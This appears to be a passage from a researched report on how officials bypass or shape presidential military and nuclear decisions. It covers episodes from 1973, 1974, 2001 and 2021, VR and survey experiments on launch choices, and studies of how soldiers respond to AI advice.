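Nixon said at a press conference on October 26 that he had ordered the alert "shortly after midnight", but Moorer had sent the order before midnight. In his memoirs, Nixon gave himself a smaller role. He wrote that Haig told him about Brezhnev's letter, and that he asked Haig and Kissinger to meet and plan a firm reaction because "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert".

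Other officials gave different accounts. *An Implied Soviet Threat Spurred U.S. Forces' Alert*, the CIA's copy of a November 1973 newspaper report, cites officials as saying that the alert was in effect by 2:30 a.m. and that Nixon formally authorized it half an hour later. Schlesinger recalled that Haig kept leaving the meeting and returning to say what the president had or had not agreed to. The OSD Historical Office doubts this and suggests that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger remembered the night in a way that protected the idea that the president had been in charge. According to the office's history, Haig told Nixon about the night's events the next morning, Kissinger briefed him at 8:00, and Nixon approved what they had done.

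The best evidence is the 10:20 phone call, because the transcript dates from that night, before anyone had a decision to defend. It shows that Kissinger had not spoken to Nixon about the letter and did not want to yet. It doesn't rule out a later conversation between Haig and Nixon, but the accounts that include one disagree about what happened. Even if the memoir is accurate, Nixon only asked for firmness and mentioned an alert as one possibility, and his aides chose the alert level, the forces and the wording of a letter to a nuclear-armed rival.

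Whether Nixon was fit to decide is harder to establish. Burr notes that Nixon had apparently been drinking heavily that evening. Phone transcripts from about two weeks earlier show that he was too drunk to take a call from the British prime minister, Edward Heath (Taipei Times, 2004). But within days of that call he had overruled Kissinger's caution and ordered a full-scale airlift of weapons to Israel, and the Pentagon's historians think he understood that problem better than Kissinger did. His advisers may have been right to worry about him on October 24, but they did not find out what he would have said.

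Schlesinger probably had the legal power to order the alert, since the defense secretary is in the chain of command and raising readiness is not an attack. The letter is harder to defend because Brezhnev wrongly believed he was reading the president's words.

### Schlesinger's instructions, 1974

Ten months later, Nixon was about to resign, and Schlesinger worried about what orders might come from the White House. In the popular version of the story, which Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* repeats, he asked officers to check with him first if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch.

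Two weeks after Nixon's resignation, newspapers reported that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him of any White House orders and not to act without his approval. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* says that Ford, by then president, was stunned to learn that Schlesinger was the source of the story. Schlesinger confirmed it in a later interview and, without singling out nuclear weapons, said his instructions covered any order that had not come through him.

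History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story because no document or other official supports it. General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent commanders a message on August 8 advising greater vigilance, but it did not mention blocking the president. The lack of documents does not disprove the story, since someone giving such an instruction would have good reason not to write it down. A later chapter of the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* credits Schlesinger with making sure that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. This gives Schlesinger too much credit, because there is no evidence that Nixon tried to give any.

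For conventional forces, the instruction mostly restated the existing chain of command. It could also have stopped a White House aide from giving orders in Nixon's name, a risk Schlesinger knew about from the previous October. The instruction had no legal force against a nuclear order from Nixon himself. The secretary had no veto, so an officer who waited for Schlesinger's permission would have been disobeying the president.

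### Milley's meeting and calls, January 2021

General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In a book published that September, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that Milley then called in senior officers from the Pentagon's command center to review the procedures for a nuclear launch. According to Axios, they also reported that he assured Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, that the military would not allow anything "crazy, illegal, immoral or unethical". The book describes two calls Milley made to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30, 2020 and January 8, 2021. He reportedly told Li that the United States was not going to attack and, in the first call, that he would warn him if it were.

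Milley confirmed the calls and the meeting under oath to the Senate Armed Services Committee later that month, but gave a different account of their purpose. He testified that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an American attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that the defense secretary's staff had coordinated the calls. He had told Pelosi that only the president could order a launch, and he denied trying to put himself in the chain of command. Christopher Miller, who was acting defense secretary in January, said he had not authorized that month's call. The calls and the meeting are well established, but the exact words and the authorization remain in dispute.

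Milley's position was legally weaker than Schlesinger's because the chairman has no command authority. He could remind officers of a procedure that normally includes him, but he could not require them to include him before they obeyed the president. Senior officers of rival countries routinely call each other, but a promise to warn China of an attack the president had ordered would not be routine, and no law gives a chairman the power to make one.

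### A safeguard or a breach of civilian control

People who defend these steps argue that sole authority leaves no formal remedy that works fast enough when a president is drunk or unstable. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet take power from a president who cannot do the job, but in October 1973 there was no vice president to begin the process. Defenders therefore think it would be irresponsible for an official who believes the president is impaired to do nothing. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

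Ford thought Schlesinger's conduct was "inexcusable", partly because it implied that military commanders might join in something illegal. Some officers were also offended. On the day Nixon left, Schlesinger sent commanders a message promising the department's loyalty to Ford. Moorer, who had retired by then, called the message "ridiculous" because no officer could act outside the chain of command. His argument is a fair answer to fears of a coup, but it doesn't address the danger of a reckless order given through the chain of command.

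The stronger objection is that voters, who can remove a president, have no say over which official decides that the president is unfit. That official may be wrong, and nobody else can check the decision if the instruction is private. Milley's case is worse than Schlesinger's in this respect because Milley was a serving officer, while Schlesinger was at least a civilian whom the Senate had confirmed to run the Pentagon.

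In a real missile attack, having to find Schlesinger or Milley first could also use up most of the few minutes left to respond. If an adversary learned of the arrangement, it might doubt that the United States would retaliate at all. Private reassurance can also mislead. After Nixon boasted about the crisis at his press conference, Kissinger asked Haig to call Dobrynin in the president's name and soften the remarks. In the National Security Archive's *Telcon General Haig / Amb. Dobrynin*, Haig says he has just come from seeing Nixon. Dobrynin could not tell whether the message came from the president.

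The case for stepping in is much stronger when a president demands a strike and there is no warning of an incoming attack, because delay then does little harm. But Schlesinger's instruction, as he described it, made no exception for a real attack. Formal proposals to require a second approval would at least settle in advance who may object and when.

Neither Schlesinger nor Milley is known to have stopped an order. The officials of October 1973 had far more effect because they started an action themselves and much of the preparation was already done. The services had defined the readiness levels years before, so one short order from Moorer was enough to move forces on several continents. Kissinger arrived with a draft of the reply to Brezhnev, and Haig controlled access to Nixon. Software that keeps finished plans and messages ready would make it even easier for officials to act this way,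 and would give a president who is asleep or out of contact less chance to find out and respond.

When Kissinger briefed Nixon at 8:00 a.m., the alert was already on the radio and the Soviets had had the letter for more than two hours. Nixon could still have canceled the alert, but that would have meant publicly backing down from a warning sent in his name. He approved the alert, and the briefing for Congress began at 8:40.

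## The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Unlike Richard Nixon during the 1973 alert, George W. Bush was awake on September 11, 2001, and wanted to take part, but he was traveling and kept losing contact with Washington. From a bunker under the White House, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down a hijacked airliner that seemed to be minutes away. The airliner had already crashed in Pennsylvania, and the pilots circling Washington at the time never received the order.

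Al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York, at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m., and a third into the Pentagon at 9:37. When passengers on the fourth, United 93, fought back, the hijackers crashed it into a field at 10:03, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The fullest account of the government's response comes from the 9/11 Commission, an independent panel that Congress created in 2002. Its investigators had tapes and logs from that morning, which contradicted several of the military's later statements.

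### A plan for a different kind of hijacking

US air defense depended on two agencies. Controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could track airliners and talk to them, while NORAD, which guards North American airspace, had the fighters. Their joint plan assumed that a hijacked pilot would signal for help and that there would be time to pass a request through FAA headquarters, the Pentagon's command center and the defense secretary's office. Under the plan, a fighter would then follow the airliner from five miles behind.

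Officials understood that only the president or the defense secretary could order fighters to shoot down an airliner. When a commissioner asked in 2003 where this rule was written, the staff could not find a statute. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, the staff thought the rule was probably in National Security Council documents, and that NORAD's rules might have let its commander act alone. But the people who wrote NORAD's rules had an attack from abroad in mind, and the Commission doubted that a NORAD commander would have used them against an airliner.

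Controllers in Boston ignored the plan and phoned NORAD's northeastern sector, in upstate New York, at 8:37. The sector therefore had nine minutes' notice of the first crash and no advance notice of the other three.

### Different facts on different calls

At 9:21 the FAA in Boston told the Northeast Air Defense Sector that American 11, the first hijacked plane, was still flying and heading for Washington. It had hit the World Trade Center about 35 minutes earlier. The 9/11 Commission never found out where in the FAA the mistake began. The sector sent fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to intercept American 11, and the error soon reached the Pentagon. In the Department of Defense's *Air Threat Conference and DDO Conference* (2001), a partial transcript of the military's main conference call, the officer in charge announces that someone has just confirmed the plane is in the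 air, and NORAD, repeating the FAA's error, concurs.

Meanwhile, a real hijacked plane, American 77, was approaching Washington. Its hijackers had turned off the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude. FAA radar still tracked the plane, but controllers in Indianapolis could not see it for just over eight minutes. According to the 9/11 Commission's notes, their software did not allow them to display radar data without a transponder signal from two of the radars covering the area. When the plane reappeared on their screens, it was flying east, but they were looking west along its planned route. At 9:34 the military learned that the plane was missing, and only because the air defense sector had phoned another FAA center to ask about American 11.

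FAA headquarters learned at 9:34 that hijackers had taken United 93. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters. At 9:49 an official at the FAA's traffic command center warned headquarters that somebody would have to decide within about ten minutes whether to send them. Headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room", and it never made the request. The northeastern air defense sector first heard of the hijacking from Cleveland at 10:07, four minutes after the plane crashed.

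By 9:30 the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each set up a conference, but none of the three connected the people tracking the planes with the people commanding the fighters. The Pentagon officer assigned to the FAA's call listened only now and then because he found little value in it. The White House video link did not reach the room where the Pentagon's staff were managing the crisis, so when Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs later joined the video conference, they could not give that staff guidance.

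Operators struggled to add the FAA to the Pentagon's call because of faulty equipment and missing secure phone numbers. The FAA representative who finally joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's leaders. When the officer in charge asked who was controlling the aircraft over Washington, the representative said that civilian controllers were, if there were any aircraft there. The officer then asked NORAD, which told him to stand by. NORAD may have answered later. According to The Week's *Inside the Holy Grail of 9/11 documents*, the Pentagon cut passages from the released transcript, including conversations between Cheney and Rumsfeld.

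### The order from the bunker

Bush was reading with schoolchildren in Florida when he heard about the second crash. As far as the Commission could determine, nobody traveling with him was in contact with the Pentagon during the next half hour. His plane took off at about 9:54 without a destination, because Cheney and the Secret Service had urged him to stay away from Washington. His line to the bunker kept cutting off. For a while he couldn't reach Rumsfeld, who had gone outside to help with the rescue at the Pentagon.

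Much of the information that reached Bush was wrong. Zelikow (2004), the Commission's executive director, recorded in *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* that Bush remembered a colonel telling him, incorrectly, that Air Force One was a target. When Bush asked how he knew, the colonel said he had called the White House Situation Room. Bush also heard a false report that his ranch in Texas was under attack.

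Cheney reached the bunker's conference room at about 9:58. Four minutes later the Secret Service began reporting that a plane was heading for Washington. Sometime between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide said it was 80 miles away and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney said yes, in about the time "it takes a batter to decide to swing", according to his chief of staff, Scooter Libby. The aide soon returned and said the plane was 60 miles away, and Cheney said yes again.

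No radar was detecting a plane at either distance. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the Secret Service and its contact at the FAA were watching a display of United 93's projected path. The Commission's final report states slightly less firmly that the FAA was using such a display. In *9-11*, Miles Kara, a former member of the Commission's staff, attributes the track to a new flight plan that controllers in Cleveland had entered. The computer could therefore keep moving the plane's symbol toward Washington after the plane had crashed. Using a projection was not wrong in itself, but it reached Cheney as a distance in miles, which sounded like an observation.

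Cheney had no place in the chain of command, so his order was proper only if Bush had already authorized it. Both men told the Commission that Bush had approved shooting down hijacked airliners in an earlier call. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of it. But no document from that morning mentions the call, even though Libby and Cheney's wife were both taking notes nearby. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, was also at the table and had heard nothing about prior approval. After Cheney had given the order twice, Bolten suggested that he confirm it with the president, and Cheney called Bush at 10:18. Bush's press secretary made the first written reference to the authority at 10:20.

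The earlier call may well have happened, since the logs are incomplete and Rice's memory supports it. But Cheney placed the discussion just after he reached the bunker, while Bush thought it might have been on the plane, on the tarmac or on the stairs. The missing notes are a good reason to doubt the call, but they don't prove that it never happened. Bolten made the only recorded challenge in the room, and it concerned Cheney's authority. Like John McCone's objection to Lyndon Johnson in 1964, it did not address the main factual claim. Presidential approval would have made the order proper, but that claim would still have been wrong, because there was no plane to shoot down.

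### From the bunker to the cockpit

The table compares the time of each step with the time of United 93's crash. Some of the times are estimates, and those from the Pentagon's conference call could be off by about three minutes.

| Time | Step | Minutes after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | NORAD's northeastern sector learns of the hijacking | 4 |
| 10:10 | The sector tells pilots over Washington not to shoot | 7 |
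| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney first authorizes fighters to engage | 7–12 |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer passes this to the Pentagon | 11–16 |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order | 15 |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the sector | 28 |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order | 36 |

Cheney decided in seconds, but the order took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. During that time, NORAD's regional headquarters was telling its sectors that peacetime rules of engagement (ROE), which govern when to fire, still applied. In NORAD's chat log (NORAD, 2001), the western sector asks at 10:11 which rules apply, and the headquarters replies five minutes later, "Peacetime ROE still".

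The wording of the order also changed. At 10:12, according to a Pentagon chronology in the Commission's files, fighters could take out an aircraft if they confirmed that hijackers controlled it. In the 10:16 entry, they were cleared to engage any aircraft inbound to Washington "without authorization", which could mean either that the aircraft had no permission to be there or that the pilots needed none to fire. In the 10:31 chat message, the condition was that an aircraft did "not respond". At 10:42 the headquarters added that the purpose was to save lives on the ground.

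The officers in the northeastern sector read the message at once but did not pass it on. Their commander told the Commission that he had not known its ramifications, and two other officers were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots from Langley therefore kept their existing instruction to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Nobody had told them about the hijackings, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he suspected a Russian cruise missile.

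Cheney knew none of this, and when word reached the bunker that a plane was down in Pennsylvania, he thought the fighters had shot it down. At 10:39 Rumsfeld asked him whether the order had reached the fighters. Cheney mistakenly said that it had, and added that he understood they had "already taken a couple of aircraft out".

The Commission estimated that if the passengers had not fought back, United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the order reached the sector. NORAD officials insisted that they would have stopped the plane. They testified in 2003 that the FAA had warned them about it at 9:16, but the hijackers did not attack the crew until 9:28. Judging by the tapes, the passengers very probably saved the Capitol or the White House, and the order made no difference to United 93.

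### The fighters from Andrews

The Secret Service had meanwhile sought fighters from the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington. General David Wherley, who commanded them, spoke by phone to an agent who was on a second phone with another agent at the White House. The White House agent said he was relaying Cheney's instructions to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this as "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the pilot, and gave that instruction to the crews who took off from 10:42 onward.

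Two groups of fighters were now over the capital under different rules: the pilots from Langley were to identify aircraft, while those from Andrews could fire on their own judgment. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command center knew about the Andrews fighters' rules that morning. Bush and Cheney did not know that the Andrews fighters had been launched. When the Commission's chairman told Bush in 2004 that the Secret Service had given the order, Bush was surprised and asked him to repeat it.

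Unlike the officials of 1973, the people involved apparently did not intend to leave the president out. They believed they were carrying out the White House's wishes, but each time the order was passed on, someone else could decide what those wishes were. Kara thinks the Secret Service called on Andrews because of United 93's projected track, even though the agency and the bunker had already heard about the crash. Bunk's *‘We May Have to Shoot Down This Aircraft’* describes fighter pilots who were prepared to ram the airliner's cockpit. The Pentagon did not send out written rules of engagement until after 1 p.m.

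### What faster data would have changed

Better equipment would have fixed some of this. If the software in Indianapolis had shown all the available radar data, controllers could have seen American 77 turn around. A display shared by the FAA and NORAD might have given the military half an hour's warning about United 93. The display would also have needed to distinguish radar positions from projected ones and show how old each was. An airliner at 500 miles an hour travels more than 40 miles in five minutes, so even a radar position quickly goes out of date. If each cockpit had automatically confirmed receipt of orders, Cheney would have known that the Langley pilots did not have his.

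Other failures had little to do with speed. FAA headquarters knew about United 93 for 29 minutes before the crash and did not tell the military. The order reached the sector by instant message, but the officers' uncertainty about its meaning delayed it there. They needed rules written and practiced beforehand. Cheney told the Commission that new civilian leaders should take a short course built on exercises and scenarios, because they arrive without knowing what questions to ask.

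Faster links could also have made things worse, because the false report about American 11 would have reached more people sooner. At about 10:30 officials in the bunker heard of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again told the military to take it out, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter. A pilot close enough to see it would probably have held fire, but only if the pilot took time to look, as the Langley crews' instructions required. At 10:54 NORAD's regional headquarters sent its sectors a list of nine incidents and suspicious aircraft, including crashes at Camp David and in Kentucky that had never happened.

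Bush told the Commission that Air Force One now had secure live video, but good communications would not prevent confusion in an emergency. On the afternoon of September 11, he reached a base in Nebraska, where officers could brief him in person. Within about two minutes they asked him to authorize shooting down a flight from Madrid, and he told them to follow their rules of engagement. A few minutes later they told him the plane had landed in Madrid.

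## The Nuclear Biscuit experiment: ordinary people and officials in the president's chair

Dick Cheney advised new leaders to practice for emergencies, but presidents have rarely practiced for nuclear war. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill, as Borger (2021) reports in *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Other presidents occasionally joined tabletop exercises but more often sent someone in their place. Weiner and Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation that puts other people in the president's role. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes.

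### Fifteen minutes in the bunker

The participant puts on goggles and sits at the president's desk while a television reports Russian troop movements. A siren sounds, and an officer takes the participant by elevator to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles from Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos. About two million Americans would die. During the briefing, a Secret Service officer talks over the voice about evacuating by helicopter. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic.

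A general from Strategic Command then points to a clock that started at 15 minutes. If it reaches zero without a decision, he warns, the United States will lose its entire force of land-based missiles. A military aide opens a briefcase and lays out three options:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missile silos, main submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| 2 | A full-scale version of the same attack | 10–25 million |
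| 3 | War industries and the Russian leadership as well | 30–45 million |

Even the smallest option would kill at least twice as many people as the Russian attack. The clock is also easy to misread, because American submarines could still retaliate after it runs out.

Borger, a journalist at The Guardian, asked whether hackers could have faked the warning. His aides said nobody could be sure, and the national security adviser, who had arrived late, remembered something in the daily briefing about a cyberattack on the warning network. But one aide asked him how he would face the country if he failed to respond. D'Agostino (2022) reports in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* that players who hesitate hear the line "Mr. President, I need your guidance!"

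Borger rejected all three options. He ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, but only after the first missiles had landed and proved the warning real. Players can therefore give an order outside the listed options if they think of one themselves. Borger spent the last few minutes of the countdown frozen, unable to think of anything else to do.

### How many people launched

Weiner and Kütt collected their data in autumn 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment, which changed something between groups to see what difference it made, and two controlled observations, which recorded what people did in a fixed situation. Some of the better-known players took part in demonstrations rather than in the study. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*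 describes a demonstration for more than 30 senior congressional staff in January 2022, after data collection had ended.

Accounts conflict on the main result. The Financial Times reported that 90 percent of 79 participants launched nuclear weapons. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond", which fits that figure. But in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, Riles puts the share at two-thirds, which would be about 18 fewer of the 79 participants.

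The two figures may cover different groups of participants. They may also differ in whether delayed retaliation counts as a launch, since someone who gives Borger's order authorizes a nuclear attack but launches nothing before time runs out. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a data deposit whose record lists no related publication, provides transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterward. Other researchers could use these to count the launches again under a single definition. Both figures suggest that a clear majority chose to launch, but neither is reliable enough to show whether the professionals were more careful than the students.

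Weiner told Borger that participants wished they knew more or found something unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thinks some chose an option just to make the experience end. According to Riles, Weiner also found that people fell back on familiar language and institutional habits, and tried to protect the missiles more than human lives. The general's warning encourages this, because the deadline he gives is based only on when the missiles would be lost.

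In a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. The launches alone are weak evidence for this, because someone who believes the warning and thinks the threat of retaliation must be kept credible could launch for coherent reasons. Stronger evidence is that people made an irreversible choice while wanting information they did not have, when they could still have waited.

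### The option to wait

Weiner later tested part of this in a survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people saw only nuclear options with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit choice not to launch. More people declined to launch when they were given that choice. Many who chose it would apparently otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they wanted to refuse all along but, under pressure, did not think to ask for another option.

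Listing refusal as an option matters in practice, even though a president can always refuse. If it is unlisted, the president has to remember it while people are shouting, and then defend it against staff who have prepared something different. Nobody has written down how it would work, such as who takes command if the president dies while waiting. And when every listed option is an attack, the smallest attack looks like the moderate choice. Alexander George saw a similar problem in ordinary policy debates, where an option without staff to develop it rarely gets a fair hearing.

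Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch", "pause and verify" and non-nuclear responses on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Weiner sees no harm in requiring a no-launch option. That is mostly right, since the requirement takes no power away from the president. But the wording of the new option would also influence the choice. The same decision could be described as "pause and verify", which sounds prudent, or "accept the loss of the missile force", which sounds like surrender. A fair menu would state what would be lost by waiting and which forces would survive to retaliate.

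Borger writes that whoever narrows the options has enormous power, and that all anyone knows about this person is that they come from the military. The second claim is too strong, because White House guidance and legal reviews also shape the real plans. But a president in a crisis sees only the final list of options. The same would be true if software drafted the list, and the developers' choice about whether to include waiting by default could affect every decision made with it.

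### Surveys on a nuclear strike against Iran

Most experiments on nuclear use are much simpler than the Nuclear Biscuit. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a study in which Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran, modeled on Harry Truman's dilemma in 1945. Continuing the ground war would kill 20,000 Americans, while a nuclear strike on a city could end the war. About 56 percent preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. In both cases around 59 percent would have supported a president who ordered it.

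For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues gave versions of this story to 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. They varied the expected American deaths from 100 to 40,000, and some versions did not mention troop deaths. Respondents chose between the ground war, which the United States would win anyway, and a single nuclear strike.

When troop deaths were not mentioned, about one in seven people chose the strike. At 40,000 American deaths, 50 percent of those shown a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians chose it, as did 36 percent of those shown one that would kill two million. Up to about 8,000 American deaths, the two groups chose the strike at similar rates, even though one strike would kill twenty times as many civilians. The psychologists call this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

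Support also depended on how the benefit was framed. One version of the strike would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and another from 8,000 to zero. Both would save 8,000 soldiers, but more participants supported the strike that left no American deaths. An adviser could make a plan more attractive just by choosing the starting point for the comparison.

The researchers then told everyone that the military had found a second target, so respondents could now choose the ground war or either strike. The table shows the share who chose any nuclear strike.

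| Strike offered first | One strike on the menu | Both strikes on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

In the group that started with the larger strike, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One respondent hated thinking this way but found it "kind of like a bargain".

Fixed views can explain only part of the 12-point increase. Someone who thinks that two million deaths are too many but 100,000 are acceptable can only express that once the smaller strike is available. But by the second question both groups faced the same three choices, and chance had decided which strike each person saw first. If their views had been fixed, the two groups should have ended up at about the same level. Instead, they were almost eight percentage points apart, so roughly two-thirds of the increase seems to come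 from having considered the worse strike first.

Scientific American attributes the shift to the decoy effect, a marketing trick in which a seller adds a poor option to make an existing one look better. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* rejects that label for the main result, because the researchers added the less destructive option. The real test of a decoy was in the other group, where they added the worse strike and total support hardly changed. An official who wanted a president to approve a limited strike would apparently do better to propose a huge one first and then a smaller one.

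The researchers also measured respondents' attitudes to punishment by counting how many of eight views each person held, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People with five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those with one or none. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans supported the smaller strike, compared with 20.6 percent of Democrats, but support was nearly equal among the most punitive members of each party. Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less willing when it did not.

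### From participants to presidents

Nobody dies in a simulation, so some players may launch out of curiosity or because launching seems to be the point of the game. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because real stakes might make a president more careful but would also add fear, which a headset can only partly reproduce. The survey respondents faced even less pressure, since they read a mock news article at home for a small payment.

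Presidents also have intelligence briefings and experienced staff that the students lacked. This objection would be stronger if presidents practiced making this decision. A more serious difference is that the simulation starts after a high-confidence warning has reached the president. In 1979 and 1980, duty officers rejected the false alarms before that point. When an alarm reached Boris Yeltsin in 1995, he waited, although he faced only one rocket, compared with 299 in the simulation.

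The Nuclear Biscuit's script creates much of the pressure to answer quickly. The siren, the late adviser and the general's tone all add to it, and a player who asks to call Vladimir Putin learns that he is unavailable. Each detail is plausible, but the combination is unusually bad. The project's main funder was Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* promoted an early version as a look at "U.S. nuclear warfighting strategy". Global Zero's role makes it more important to test whether the findings hold with a calmer general or a punctual adviser, but it is no reason to dismiss them.

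The surveys have the opposite weakness. They isolate the effect of a menu well, but the choices are unrealistically clear-cut. In most versions, a nuclear strike was certain to prevent any further American deaths, which no honest adviser could guarantee. Overall support also varies between studies. Fewer people chose the smaller strike in 2024 than in the 2017 study, even though the number of American lives at stake had risen from 20,000 to 40,000. The differences between randomly assigned groups are therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

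The scenario has become less remote since the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. Slovic and McDermott (2026) warn in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president shows many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise nuclear strike. In the surveys, such traits mattered on average across thousands of people, but these results cannot predict what one president will do.

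In the Iran scenario, unlike in the Nuclear Biscuit, no missiles are incoming and the president has time to consult. Daniel Post, who co-wrote *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* and once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, sees little benefit in sole authority when a decision is not urgent. He argues in NTI's *Risky Business* that procedures could require a president to hear from the cabinet, military advisers and the NSC in such cases. Consultation would give someone a chance to ask for a missing option. It might do less to counter the effect of framing choices as losses, since Joshua Kertzer's experiments found that groups gambled to avoid a loss about as readily as individuals did.

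## How soldiers and crisis professionals respond to machine advice

The Nuclear Biscuit tested how people choose from a list of strikes, but not whether they treat advice differently when it comes from software. Other researchers have studied that question with officer cadets, serving soldiers and emergency officials. People in these jobs usually see a machine recommendation long before a president does, and they decide whether to pass it on.

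The best-known worry is that soldiers and crisis professionals will approve whatever the machine proposes. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). The Israeli military disputes this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that being listed in it does not make someone a lawful target. Experiments with soldiers have mostly found that they distrust or ignore the machine instead.

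### Measuring both errors at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same people. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took a survey of about 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same exercise in 2022. To match the cadets, they selected only people aged 25 or under who had attended university from the full 2022 sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

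Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then learned what an AI system or a human analyst had concluded and could keep or change their answer. Whether the advice was right was random. The survey also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

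Each person did five practice rounds, five easier rounds and five harder ones. The error rates come only from the easier rounds, because the harder pictures hid one feature completely and nobody could check the advice against them. The researchers counted switching to a wrong answer from the AI as automation bias, and not switching to a right one as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
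| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Both groups seem to have rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

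The figure for aversion has a more serious problem, because it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The study counts 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to switch, but would still count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so most of their 229 "rejections" were probably agreements. The figure also could not rise much above 50 percent in either group, since only about half the advice was correct. The nearly identical rates are poor evidence that cadets and civilians distrust AI equally, or that either group distrusts it very much.

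Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own first answers. They also could not test whether people miss what a machine fails to flag, because participants who received no advice moved on to the next picture.

The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often is stronger. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain it, though they cannot prove this. Cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent otherwise, while the public's rate hardly changed. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference to the cadets. This is roughly how one would want an officer to behave, since an adviser's record is a better reason to trust it than whether it is human or AI.

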